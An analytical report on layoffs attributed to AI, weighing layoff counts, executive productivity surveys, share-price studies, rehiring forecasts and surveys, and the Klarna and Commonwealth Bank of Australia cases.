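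Some totals differ because they come from different sources. In early October, Duarte's regularly updated *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (2025) put the 2026 total at more than 170,000 job cuts, when Challenger's was about 120,000. Duarte includes cuts that companies blamed on automation in general.

Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs separately counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Challenger counted 193,226 from the start of 2023 through October 2026, about 15,000 fewer. Both teams have to interpret vague announcements, which could easily explain a difference of that size, and their counts for October alone were nearly the same.

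Both counts miss jobs that disappear without an announcement, through a hiring freeze or attrition. Goldman tries to capture such losses with a separate model. In June, it estimated AI's net effect at about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in the industries AI affects.

### Employers have changed what they say

In the first half of 2025, Challenger found only 75 job cuts that employers explicitly attributed to AI, CFO Dive reported. In the first half of 2026, it found 101,743. AI improved a great deal in that year, but that alone can't explain a more than thousandfold increase.

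A large part of the increase comes from a change in wording. Employers attributed about 20,000 other cuts in the first half of 2025 to technology such as automation, and Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, suspected at the time that some of them were due to AI. The firm's "possibly AI" category held 20,219 cuts in all of 2025, but only 12 in the first eight months of 2026. Employers who used to cite a technological update now seem to cite AI. If we add the technology cuts to the 75, the increase from one year to the next is about fivefold, which is still large.

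Andy Challenger says that blaming layoffs on AI can win over investors but put off employees and applicants, and that companies have gone from "hedging to aggressively citing it". He expects them to become more careful again as regulation takes shape. If he is right, neither the rise in layoffs attributed to AI nor a later fall would be good evidence that AI had started or stopped replacing people.

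### Why other estimates are much lower

Gartner's estimate that AI caused less than 1% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 and Challenger's 21% for 2026 cover different periods and count different kinds of layoffs. Gartner counted only layoffs that resulted from AI making employees more productive, which leaves out most cuts made in anticipation of AI or to fund it. Employers also hardly mentioned AI in the first half of 2025. Challenger counted 75 cuts that they attributed to AI, or 0.01% of the 744,308 that US employers announced in those six months, which is well below Gartner's limit of 1%.

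For the second half of 2025, McDaniel's figure for Gartner was about 10%, close to the 12% calculated from Challenger's data. Most of the apparent conflict between the two firms therefore comes from comparing different periods. Gartner may still be right that few of the cuts reflected work that AI had actually taken over, but its early figure can't show whether that is true for 2026.

Customer service is a useful test, since answering routine questions is among the jobs AI does best. In an earlier release on its customer service survey, Gartner (2025) reported that only 20% of leaders had reduced the number of agents (here, human staff) because of AI. Another 55% had kept staffing stable while serving more customers. The 31% from Gartner's later release is higher because it includes leaders who were only planning layoffs. The 63% who were shrinking their teams through attrition probably includes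 plans too, since it is hard to reconcile with the 55% whose staffing was stable.

The leaders with stable staffing may still have saved money. If a department handles more requests with the same staff, the company has avoided hiring, which a count of layoffs won't show. The 20% figure is a share of leaders, not jobs, so the share of customer service jobs lost to AI was presumably much smaller.

Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026) looked at the whole economy. The firm accepted anecdotal evidence that AI was already eliminating some jobs, but concluded that companies did not appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. Its main argument was that productivity, the amount an economy produces per worker or per hour, was generally not growing faster. If AI were doing the work of large numbers of former employees, productivity growth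 would speed up because fewer people would be producing the same output.

This is a good argument against mass replacement, but it is little help in judging the cuts that Challenger counts. The United States has roughly 160 million people on payrolls. If AI had fully taken over the work of all 142,393 people in the 2026 total, output per worker would have risen by less than 0.1%, too little to notice in the national statistics.

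The briefing also compared AI-attributed cuts with all job losses. Between 1.5 million and 1.8 million Americans lose their jobs in a typical month, most of them without the kind of announcement Challenger tracks. AI-attributed cuts in 2026 average about 13,000 a month, which is 21% of announced cuts but less than 1% of all job losses.

Oxford Economics published its briefing before most of the cuts attributed to AI had happened, and warned that the situation could change quickly. Newer evidence is mixed. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director in October that the data did not show AI replacing workers en masse. Goldman's December figures show weaker payroll growth and higher unemployment in the parts of the economy that use AI more, but this correlation may have other causes, such as the end of the technology sector's hiring boom.

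None of these estimates conflicts with the 80% from Gartner's executive survey. A large manufacturer, for example, might have been testing an AI agent in its finance department in 2025 when orders fell and it let its workforce shrink by 3% through attrition. It would belong in the 80%, but because it announced no layoffs and never blamed AI, it would add nothing to Challenger's count or Goldman's. Its customer service managers would not be among the 20% who cut staff because of AI, none of its lost jobs would count towards Gartner's 1%, and it would have no AI layoffs to evaluate.

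## Productivity and share prices at companies that cut

Gartner's finding of equal layoff rates relies on executives' own reports of their returns. Other researchers have studied companies' productivity and how their share prices change after they announce a cut.

Most productivity research compares companies by how much they use AI, not by whether they cut jobs because of it. It can show whether AI was saving a typical company enough work to need fewer people, but not how companies fared after layoffs. The exception is a University of Pittsburgh project that tries to connect the layoffs themselves with productivity.

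### The claim that 90% of executives see no gain

This claim spread in August 2026. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, attributed it to a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Three days later, Tangermann (2026), in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*, attributed it to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which circulates economists' working papers. Both were referring to the same paper, *Firm Data on AI* by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026).

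NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) reports on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's central bank and Macquarie University asked them the same questions about how AI had affected their own firms over the past three years. More than 90% reported no effect on employment, and 89% reported none on labor productivity. The average productivity gain was 0.29%.

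An earlier summary by Yotzov and colleagues gives a lower figure, "over 80%", for firms reporting no effect on either employment or productivity. The figures are compatible, because if 90% report no effect on employment and 89% report none on productivity, between 79% and 89% must report no effect on either.

About 31% of the firms did not use AI, so they could hardly have gained from it. If everyone who reported a productivity effect worked at a firm that used AI, then 16% of the firms using it (11 of every 69) saw an effect and 84% saw none. But many of these firms may have used AI very little. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

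Tangermann wrote that the lack of productivity gains from AI was not stopping executives from laying people off. The survey is poor evidence for this, because more than 90% of the executives surveyed said AI had not changed employment at their firms. The typical firm in the survey had seen no productivity gain from AI and had not cut jobs because of it.

The main weakness is that executives estimated the effects from memory. An executive whose firm had become half a percent more productive could easily have reported no change.

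The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with productivity rising 1.4% and employment falling 0.7%. According to NBER, about two-thirds of the fall in employment would come from hiring fewer people. The rest, about 0.2% of jobs, would be lost through layoffs and other departures.

### What finance chiefs reported

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a second survey, with more detailed questions about the size of the gains. Nearly 750 American financial executives answered it, most of them chief financial officers (CFOs). The majority belong to the panel of The CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The paper appeared in March 2026, but the executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, at about the same time as those in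 the four-country survey.

On average, the executives believed that AI had raised labor productivity at their companies by 1.8% in 2025. The researchers also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and used the answers to calculate its effect on revenue per employee. The calculated gain was about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services, and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

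Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably comes from delays in revenue and from quality improvements that customers are not yet paying for. For example, an accounts team that closes the books two days sooner is more productive, but the company doesn't earn more that month. John Graham, a co-author of the paper, said in Angelo's *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (2026) that the benefits were "not really showing up yet in revenue". Another possibility is that executives overestimate what AI does for them.

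A manufacturer with 1,000 employees that is planning a cut might conclude from the 1.8% figure that it could do without 18 people, but from the 0.4% figure that it could do without only four.

The executives expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026. Large companies planned to shrink and smaller ones to grow slightly. Angelo reports that 44% of the executives planned some AI-related cuts and puts the net loss at about 502,000 jobs, which his article calls nine times the 55,000 layoffs that employers attributed to AI in 2025. That comparison is misleading because the forecast change in employment includes jobs that companies leave unfilled, while the 55,000 are announced layoffs.

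Gains in revenue per employee were most closely associated with using AI to improve products or reach customers, rather than with cutting costs alone. This fits Gartner's advice, but the measure is biased toward that result because it misses savings that don't change revenue or headcount. For example, a company that uses AI to spend less on outside lawyers may become more profitable but show no gain in revenue per employee.

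Most of the companies were also far smaller than those that made the best-known layoffs. Half had 118 or fewer employees, and half expected to spend $35,000 or less on AI in 2026. The researchers adjusted their economy-wide estimates for company size and industry, but the 1.8% is a simple average in which a firm of 50 people counts as much as one of 50,000.

### AI adoption and revenue per employee at large companies

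For large companies, the best evidence comes from *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large companies listed in the United States. The researchers had an AI model score each company's AI adoption in each year from 2016 to 2025, using every passage about AI in the companies' annual reports rather than asking executives. Scores range from 1 (no sign of adoption) to 5 (AI is central to the company's strategy and operations). In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4.

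The researchers then compared each company with itself at other times and with other companies in the same year. The table shows their estimates for companies outside the technology sector, compared with having no AI. An asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Stage of AI adoption | Revenue per employee | Net profit margin |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring (2) | −4%* | −1.7 points |
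| Piloting (3) | −4%* | −2.7 points* |
| Used in production (4) | −1% | +2.4 points |
| Deeply integrated (5) | 0% | +12.6 points* |

Yu and colleagues conclude that adoption and productivity are not significantly associated. That fairly describes the later stages, but revenue per employee was significantly lower in the early stages.

The results for profit margins (profit as a share of revenue) follow what economists call a J-curve, in which a company first pays for software, data and reorganization and gains only later. If this explains the results, a company that judged its AI during the pilot would have judged it too early. But the large gain at the end of the curve comes from very few companies, since only 19 outside the technology sector had reached the deepest stage. The estimate for their revenue per employee has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so the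 zero in the table is compatible with either a useful gain or a serious loss.

The researchers stress that these are not estimates of cause and effect, since profitable companies can more easily afford AI. The scores also depend on what companies choose to write. Apple, for instance, scored 1 every year.

The study is less informative about layoffs than about adoption. Its data end in 2025, before the large technology layoffs of early 2026, and the companies with the deepest adoption had more employees. Revenue per employee is also a poor test of a layoff, because it can rise even when the layoff hurts the company. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees and $300 million in revenue lays off 100 people, and its revenue falls to $285 million because customers leave. Revenue per employee rises from $300,000 to about $317,000, even though the company has lost $15 million in sales.

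### Do AI-linked layoffs make the remaining staff less productive?

Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, argues that AI-linked layoffs defeat their own purpose because they turn the remaining employees against AI. He and his colleagues analyzed millions of anonymous employee reviews on Glassdoor. They also used financial reports, about 10,000 transcripts of earnings calls (in which executives discuss results with investors), and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs that US public companies made over the past five years. The team's AI Sentiment Tracker covers more than 3,200 companies, according to the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*.

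Ma reports these results:

- Announcements of AI-linked job cuts became more common as announcements of AI investment did. Some companies cut first, to free money for AI.
- Employees' comments about AI were much more negative than their reviews in general, and comments about job security were the most negative.
- Employees' sentiment towards AI fell sharply when their company announced layoffs due to AI.
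- Companies whose employees were more positive about AI tended to be more productive.
- Executives were consistently optimistic about AI on earnings calls, but their tone had no significant relationship with productivity.
- Share prices on average hardly reacted to the layoff announcements.

From this he concludes that layoffs in the name of AI offset "any expected productivity increase". For that to be true, three things have to hold:

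1. AI-linked layoffs make employees more negative about AI.
2. That negativity makes them less productive.
3. The loss is at least as large as the gain from AI.

Sentiment fell when companies announced layoffs, which is good evidence that layoffs worsen it. But sentiment was getting worse elsewhere too. According to Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026), mentions of AI on Glassdoor rose 240% in the year to May 2026, and critical mentions grew faster than positive ones. To isolate the effect of a layoff, the team would need to compare the fall with the change over the same months at similar companies that had not cut jobs. Ma's article doesn't mention such a comparison. The mix of reviewers may also change after a layoff, because people who have just lost their jobs have a reason to write reviews.

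Layoffs are only part of what employees dislike about AI. HRD's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative* reports that a quarter of the Glassdoor reviewers who listed AI as a drawback also mentioned layoffs. Reviewers expressed fear of being replaced in 20% of critical comments, objected to being forced to use AI tools in 14%, and said AI was distracting from the company's main business in 13%.

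It is harder to show that negative sentiment lowers productivity. In the Miami Herald interview, Ma said that employee sentiment "significantly explains firm productivity", and then that this "basically means" negative sentiment is hurting productivity. The second statement doesn't follow from the first. When statisticians say that one thing explains another, they mean only that the two vary together. The same pattern could arise in other ways:

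- Low productivity could cause the bad mood. A struggling company has less to spend on training and pay, and its employees have more reason to fear for their jobs.
- Poor management could cause both. Axios reports that 27.5% of AI-related reviews were negative at companies whose leaders talked about AI more than they put it to use, against 7.2% at companies that concentrated on putting it to use.
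- The employees could simply be right. Some of the reviewers in Ma's research doubted that AI made them more productive. If a company has bought a bad tool, its staff will complain about it and its productivity won't improve, but the complaints are not the reason.

Executives' tone was not linked to productivity, which fits the last explanation. Employees use the tools every day and may know better than executives whether the tools work.

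Even if layoffs lower productivity through fear, the loss may be smaller than the gain from AI. Suppose a company with 10,000 employees lets 500 go because AI has taken over their work. If the remaining 9,500 become 1% less productive, the company loses the equivalent of 95 people's work and keeps most of the gain. Their productivity would have to fall by more than 5% to cancel it. Ma's article gives no figures for the fall in sentiment or for its link with productivity, so a reader can't tell whether the drop is closer to 1% or 5%.

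His research is still a good reason to count lower morale among the harms of a cut. A stronger test would compare companies that had similar productivity and reviews before the layoffs. It would also include layoffs that companies did not attribute to AI, since any layoff can frighten the people who stay.

### How an event study works

Ma also interprets the weak share-price reaction as a sign that the layoffs have hidden costs. Researchers usually measure such reactions with an event study, which separates a share's response to news from the movements it would have made anyway.

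1. The researchers choose a period before the news and measure how the share's daily return (the percentage change in its price) varied with that of the whole market. For example, *Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria* (2026), which applies the method to companies facing class-action lawsuits, uses 120 trading days and stops ten days before the period in dispute.
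2. They use that relationship to predict the share's return on the day of the news.
3. They subtract the prediction from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return.
4. They add up the abnormal returns over the days they are studying, often only a few. The total is the cumulative abnormal return.

In symbols, the abnormal return is

*AR* = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *R*ₘ),

where *R* is the share's return and *R*ₘ is the market's. *β* is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and *α* is its average daily return when the market doesn't move.

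Suppose *α* is zero and *β* is 1.2. On the day a company announces layoffs, the market falls 1% and the company's shares fall 3%. The predicted return is −1.2%, so the abnormal return is −1.8%. The next day, the market rises 0.5% and the shares rise 0.2%. The predicted return is 0.6%, so the abnormal return is −0.4%, and the cumulative abnormal return over both days is −2.2%.

The share price reaction to a layoff announcement measures how investors' expectations changed, not how the layoffs turned out. Investors can be wrong, and they react only to what surprises them. If they already expect a cut to save $1 billion a year, the price may not move when the company confirms it. Companies also often announce layoffs with quarterly results, and an event study can't separate the effects of news released on the same day.

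Ma's near-zero average does not necessarily mean that the layoffs had hidden costs. Investors may have expected the cuts or thought them too small to matter. Ma also says that the reaction was negative or close to zero for more than half of the announcements, so it was clearly positive for a sizable minority, including Block. The average may therefore combine gains at some companies with losses at others.

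### Goldman Sachs's finding of a 2% fall

Goldman Sachs analysts found a more negative reaction from investors in late 2025, according to *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025). The analysts linked recent layoff announcements by public companies to earnings reports and share prices. Most of the increase in announcements came from companies that gave what the analysts called benign reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation and new technology. Investors used to welcome such layoffs, but these companies' shares fell by an average of 2%, and by more at companies that cited restructuring.

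The analysts suspected that investors did not believe the companies' explanations. Capital expenditure, debt and interest costs grew faster that year at the companies that had announced layoffs than at others in the same industry, and profits grew more slowly, so the real reason for the cuts may have been a need to save money. This is some of the best evidence for AI washing, although the benign explanations included many kinds of restructuring, not only AI.

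It also means that the 2% doesn't measure what the layoffs cost shareholders. Investors can learn bad news about the business from an announcement even if the cut itself is sensible. Suppose they value a company at $10 billion. Its layoffs will add $100 million, but they also reveal that demand is weaker than investors thought, which takes away $300 million. The shares fall 2%, although the company would be worth even less if it had kept everyone.

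Investors can react badly to job cuts whether or not AI is involved. In a study of job-cut announcements in general, the economist Eve Caroli and her co-authors found significant losses in market value and a wave of hostile posts on Twitter. They suggest that layoffs damage a company's reputation. To show that investors particularly dislike AI-linked cuts, researchers would have to compare them with other cuts made at the same time by companies in similar financial health.

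Clifford doesn't report how many companies Goldman studied, over how many days it measured the fall, or whether it subtracted the market's movement. The difference between Goldman's 2% and Ma's near-zero average could therefore come from the choice of companies or the method.

### CNBC's count of 23 companies

The share-price figures that spread most widely in 2026 came from a simpler comparison by CNBC, which followed 23 S&P 500 companies that had explicitly tied layoffs to AI. On May 15, 2026, 13 of them (about 56%) were trading below their price on the day they announced the cuts, according to Market Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI Are Now Trading* (2026). Those 13 had fallen by about 25% on average.

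The 25% figure leaves out the other ten companies, which is easy to miss in shorter accounts. For example, the headline of TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026), a Taiwanese article, says that more than half of the companies saw their shares fall 25% after layoffs. Market Briefs gives no average for the ten whose shares did not fall, so nobody can calculate the average for all 23.

| Assumed average gain of the other ten | Average change for all 23 |
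|---|---|
| 0% | −14.1% |
| 10% | −9.8% |
| 32.5% | 0% |
| 50% | +7.6% |

Thirteen out of 23 is also close to an even split. If each share price were as likely to fall as to rise, independently of the others, 13 or more would fall about one time in three.

The companies announced their cuts at different times, so the share price changes cover different periods. Nike's shares fell about 35% in the roughly four months after its January 2026 announcement, and Salesforce's fell about 32% over more than eight months from September 2025. Market Briefs also lists a 54% fall at Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers. Fiverr is not in the S&P 500, so it may not be one of the 23.

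Over such long periods, most of the movement has nothing to do with layoffs. If a share typically moves 2% a day for unrelated reasons, those movements add up to about 20% over 100 trading days. Averaging across 23 companies reduces the noise but still leaves a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point over a single day. Nike, for example, cut nearly 800 distribution jobs, far too few to account for the loss of a third of its market value. Market Briefs itself mentions tariffs and the Iran war as other pressures on these companies.

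A fair comparison would subtract the change in the market, or better still in the share prices of similar companies, over the same period. CNBC's tally counts a share that has risen 5% since the layoffs as a success even if the market has risen 15%, and it counts a share that has fallen 10% as a failure even if its competitors have fallen 20%. Because the market was near record highs in May 2026, subtracting its gains would probably make the 23 companies look worse on average, but comparing them with their own industries could make them look better or worse.

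Even a cut that saves money may not raise a company's share price for long. Daniel Keum, a Columbia Business School professor quoted by Market Briefs, points out that if every company in an industry uses AI to cut costs, none gains an advantage. Suppose all insurers find a way to process claims with a tenth fewer staff. Competition may force them to pass the saving on to customers as lower premiums. Their profits would then be no higher than before, but an insurer that had not made the change would be worse off than the rest, because it would have to match the lower premiums with its old costs.

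## How often companies hire people back

A company that cuts staff before AI can do their work may have to hire again. News reports make it hard to tell how often this happens because they mix up forecasts of rehiring, employers' regrets and actual rehiring. For example, according to the subheading of TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (June 2026), studies found that up to 50% of companies that had replaced workers with AI were rehiring or regretting it. But the 50% figures in the article are forecasts, and its figure for companies that had already rehired or regretted their cuts is roughly a third.

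The figures also measure different things. A company can reopen a job and hire someone new for it. Most surveys count a company as having reversed its cuts even if it refills only one job in fifty.

### Forecasts

The research firm Forrester made the first well-known forecast in late 2025. In *Predictions 2026*, it expected companies to quietly reverse half of AI-attributed layoffs. Gartner followed with two forecasts, in February and September 2026.

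| Forecast | What it counts | Share | Deadline | Expected terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, late 2025 | Layoffs | 50% reversed | None given | Offshore or at lower wages |
| Gartner, February 2026 | Companies that attributed cuts to AI | 50% will rehire for similar work | 2027 | Under different job titles |
| Gartner, September 2026 | Employees laid off because AI replaced them | 30% will need to be rehired | 2029 | Often at a significantly higher cost |

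Gartner's 50% and 30% forecasts can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of companies and the second is a share of people. Suppose 100 companies each replace 100 employees with AI. If 50 of those companies later hire five people each, the February forecast has come true, although only 250 of the 10,000 jobs (2.5%) have returned. For the September forecast to come true, 3,000 people would have to return. If only half of the companies rehired, each would have to take back 60 of its 100 former employees on average.

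The September forecast that 30% of replaced workers will be rehired also implies that companies will not need to rehire the other 70%. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) reports that Tori Paulman, the Gartner analyst who presented the forecast, said the share to be rehired was closer to 40% at large enterprises, which still leaves 60% who would not be. A board would therefore be wrong to take the forecast as proof that AI-linked layoffs usually fail. Cuts that aren't reversed may still not pay off, though, since a company can leave a job empty and put up with worse service.

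None of the three forecasts has a published method, so they are best treated as expert opinion. They will also be hard to check, because an outsider is unlikely to connect a job with the original layoff if it returns under another title, in another country and without an announcement. When Gartner repeated its 30% forecast in late October, it added the condition that organizations don't overhaul their workforce planning. It also offered them a five-phase planning framework then, as Tilo (2026) reported in *AI rebounding will cost more*. If fewer people return than Gartner predicted, it could attribute the difference to better planning.

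### The 55% who regret their layoffs

*Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, August 2026) reported an older figure from Forrester, that 55% of employers regret laying off workers for AI. Harver, a company that sells hiring assessments, traces the figure in its blog post *Why 55% of Employers Now Regret AI-Driven Layoffs* through a Computerworld article to Forrester's predictions report of 2025. Forrester's free summary of that report contains the forecast about reversed layoffs, but not the 55% figure or any survey behind it.

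The number may originally come from Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software. Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025) came out about six months before Forrester's report and has the same percentage on almost the same subject, though this could be a coincidence. Orgvue's survey is easier to judge than Forrester's report because Orgvue published its method.

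The polling firm Vitreous World surveyed 1,163 senior leaders for Orgvue in February and March 2025. They worked at medium-sized or large organizations in eight countries and territories, including the United States and Britain. Of these leaders, 39% had laid off employees as a result of deploying AI, and 55% of that group admitted making wrong decisions about those layoffs. That is about 250 leaders, or 21% of those surveyed.

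Admitting "wrong decisions" is also weaker than regretting the layoffs. A leader who still thought the cuts were necessary, but had let the wrong people go, could truthfully have agreed. The wording became stronger as others repeated it. In Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*, the same 55% "said it was the wrong decision". Orgvue sells to companies that want to plan such decisions better, so it benefits from the finding that many plan them badly. The leaders were also judging the AI of early 2025, which was much less capable than today's.

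Regret is a poor guide to rehiring. An employer may regret a cut but lack the money to rehire, or may rehire because orders have grown, without regretting the cut.

### What employers report about rehiring

Robert Half, a staffing company, has published the most widely quoted figures on jobs that employers cut because of AI and later reopened. In a survey of more than 2,000 American hiring managers, the share was about 29%. *'AI rebounding'* (Hong, 2026) gives 32% for a survey that Robert Half released in July.

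The 29% is easy to mistake for a share of all employers. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* rounds it to "3 in 10 employers" without mentioning those that never cut anyone, and TechSpot gives it as a share of the companies surveyed. Hong is clearer about the July survey, describing the 32% as a share of hiring managers whose organizations had eliminated positions because of AI. The difference is large. If 800 of 2,000 managers worked at organizations that had made such cuts, 29% of them would be 232 managers, or about 12% of the whole sample.

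Hong also gives the wording as "the same or similar roles", so the survey is about jobs and doesn't show whether the people who lost them returned. The share was highest in finance, at 44%, followed by human resources at 35% and technology at 32%.

Managers in the July survey could give more than one reason for reinstating the jobs. Forty percent said the work needed institutional knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace, and 38% said it needed more human oversight and quality control than expected. Nita Chhinzer, a management professor at the University of Guelph, says in Canadian HR Reporter's *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026) that managers underestimate what they are cutting because job descriptions usually list only tasks and leave out things like noticing problems and taking initiative.

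But 39% of the managers in the July survey cited increased business demand, which is not a failure of AI. If an AI system does the work of ten people and orders then grow by a quarter, the company may need new staff even though the system works as planned. Since managers could choose more than one reason, the published figures don't show how many jobs came back only because of growth.

Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it benefits from a finding that employers need people after all. According to Robert Half's *AI in recruiting*, an outside research firm conducts its surveys. This reduces the risk of bias, but Robert Half still chooses the questions and decides which answers to publish.

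Careerminds, which sells support for laid-off employees, reports far more rehiring in its February 2026 survey of 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months. According to Human Resources Director's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*, 32.7% of organizations with AI-led layoffs had already rehired for between a quarter and half of the roles they cut, and another 35.6% had done so for more than half. Even if these organizations were all at the bottom of their ranges and the rest had rehired nobody, the average organization would have refilled 26% of the jobs it cut.

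That is a remarkable amount of rehiring for layoffs at most a year old. It would mean Gartner's forecast for 2029 had nearly come true by early 2026. Perhaps the professionals counted ordinary hiring in the same departments as rehiring, or those with a reversal to report were more willing to take part. Robert Half's figure of about a third seems more plausible as the share of employers that have reopened at least some of the jobs they cut because of AI.

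### SHL's survey of workers

SHL, which sells tests for assessing employees and job applicants, surveyed workers instead of employers. It uses the term "AI rebounding" for replacing employees with AI and then asking them back. The research firm Propeller Insights ran the online survey in June and July 2026 with 2,036 employed adults, 1,029 in the United States and 1,007 in Britain. SHL published the results in October.

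In the American sample, 19.1% said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had later asked them to return. International Business Times' *Businesses Are Learning the Cost of Rehiring AI-Driven Layoffs The Hard Way* (2026) reports a British share of 13%. The combined share was 16%, or 52% when people who had only heard of such a case are included.

The 19.1% is a share of all the Americans in the survey, most of whom AI had presumably never replaced, so it doesn't support the claim in the headline of Hong's article that "Nearly 20% of U.S. workers replaced by AI are being asked back". SHL can't give the share of replaced workers who are asked back, because it surveyed only people with jobs and so missed anyone who lost a job to AI and was still looking for work.

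The 19.1% is also impossible to believe if taken literally. It would mean that about 31 million of the roughly 160 million people on American payrolls had lost a job to AI and then been invited back. Challenger has counted only about 214,000 announced cuts attributed to AI since 2023. Even if announcements capture only a small part of the total, 31 million is about how many people in the US lose their jobs for any reason in a year and a half.

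That gap is too large to be due to chance. Some respondents may have answered "yes" because AI took over part of their work or because their employer temporarily moved them to another role. Others may have clicked through the survey without reading carefully, a common problem with paid online panels.

SHL's results on what workers would want before returning are more believable, because they don't depend on how many people AI has replaced. The most common condition was a substantial pay increase (51%), followed by guarantees of job security (42%) and openness about how the employer would use AI in the role (40%). Only 8% said they would not return under any circumstances. The survey does not show how many employers agreed to these conditions.

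### What payroll records show

Company records are better evidence of rehiring than people's memories. Visier, which sells software for analyzing workforce data, examined records covering 2.4 million employees at 142 companies around the world. About 5.3% of laid-off employees later returned to the same employer, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). The rate had been fairly stable since 2018 but had recently risen, for reasons Visier could not explain.

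These records cover layoffs of every kind, so they can't show whether companies reverse AI-linked cuts more often than other cuts. They also end before the large technology layoffs of 2026. Visier counted only people who returned to their old employer, so the records leave out jobs that went to new hires or contractors abroad.

For Gartner's 30% forecast to come true, employees replaced by AI would have to return nearly six times as often as laid-off employees in Visier's data. That could happen if companies have misjudged AI far worse than they usually misjudge their staffing needs. Until someone publishes similar records for AI-linked layoffs, an employee who loses a job to AI should not count on getting it back, even though the employer may well advertise a similar one.

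### Do the returning jobs pay more or less?

News reports conflict on whether companies pay more or less when they refill jobs they had cut. ETtoday's *AI裁員換獲利 美研究揭代價* (2026), a Taiwanese article, cites Robert Half's finding that reopened positions generally paid 20% to 35% more than before. Stan's headline describes employers as "paying them less to come back".

The evidence for lower pay is only a forecast. Stan relies on Forrester, and the passage of its report quoted in ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* begins "We predict". Forrester's analysts expect companies to give much of the work to people abroad or on lower salaries, but they don't report what any rehired employee earns.

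The reported 20% to 35% increase in pay describes real jobs, but the figure is secondhand. Robert Half's own article on the survey gives the share of employers that added jobs back and does not mention their pay. Even if the figure is correct, some of the increase may come from hiring for different jobs. More than half of the hiring managers in Robert Half's survey had added AI skills to their job descriptions, and 35% were putting more emphasis on experienced staff over beginners. A company that cuts a junior analyst and later hires a senior one will pay more without having raised anyone's salary. Gartner's "significantly higher cost" doesn't show that pay rose either, because Gartner attributes it to recruiting, training and onboarding.

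Both accounts could be true of different jobs. Suppose ten jobs each paid $100,000, and six return in the same city at $125,000 while four go abroad at $50,000. Most of the jobs now pay a quarter more, but the average falls to $95,000. An employer who wants the same people or skills back in the same place will probably pay more, and one who moves the work abroad will probably pay less. No published data show which is more common.

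### Klarna

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known case of a company changing its mind. In February 2024, Klarna announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month. Klarna said this equaled the work of 700 full-time agents.

Most of the affected agents worked for outside contractors, so Klarna could use fewer of them without laying off its own employees. Klarna's own workforce also shrank, from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, largely through attrition.

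In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had fallen as a result. Customers could get quick answers to routine questions, but some needed a person. Klarna started recruiting human agents again, at first in a very small trial of remote workers who could choose their own hours.

Klarna kept the assistant running, and by November 2025 it estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, more than before the company changed course. A spokesperson told Hong a year later that Klarna had hired only a "small number" of highly skilled people directly and needed human agents "for complex, sensitive cases". Even 85 hires, a generous reading of "small", would be only a tenth of the number of agents whose work Klarna credits to the assistant.

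Klarna therefore made limited improvements to the quality of its service and kept nearly all of the automation. It employed few of the original agents and has not said that it brought any of them back, so news reports that it replaced its staff with AI and then rehired them are wrong on both counts.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank fully reversed a much smaller cut. In July 2025 the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer incoming calls. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

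The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologized. It admitted that it had not properly considered everything relevant to the decision and that the jobs were not redundant. The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move to other roles at the bank or leave.

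The bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week should have raised doubts about cutting 45 jobs. An agent who takes 40 calls a day handles 200 in a five-day week, so the drop would save the work of about ten people. For it to save the work of 45, each would have had to handle only about nine calls a day. The bot may have done what the bank claimed while other customers called more often, in which case the mistake was in the staffing forecast rather than in the technology.

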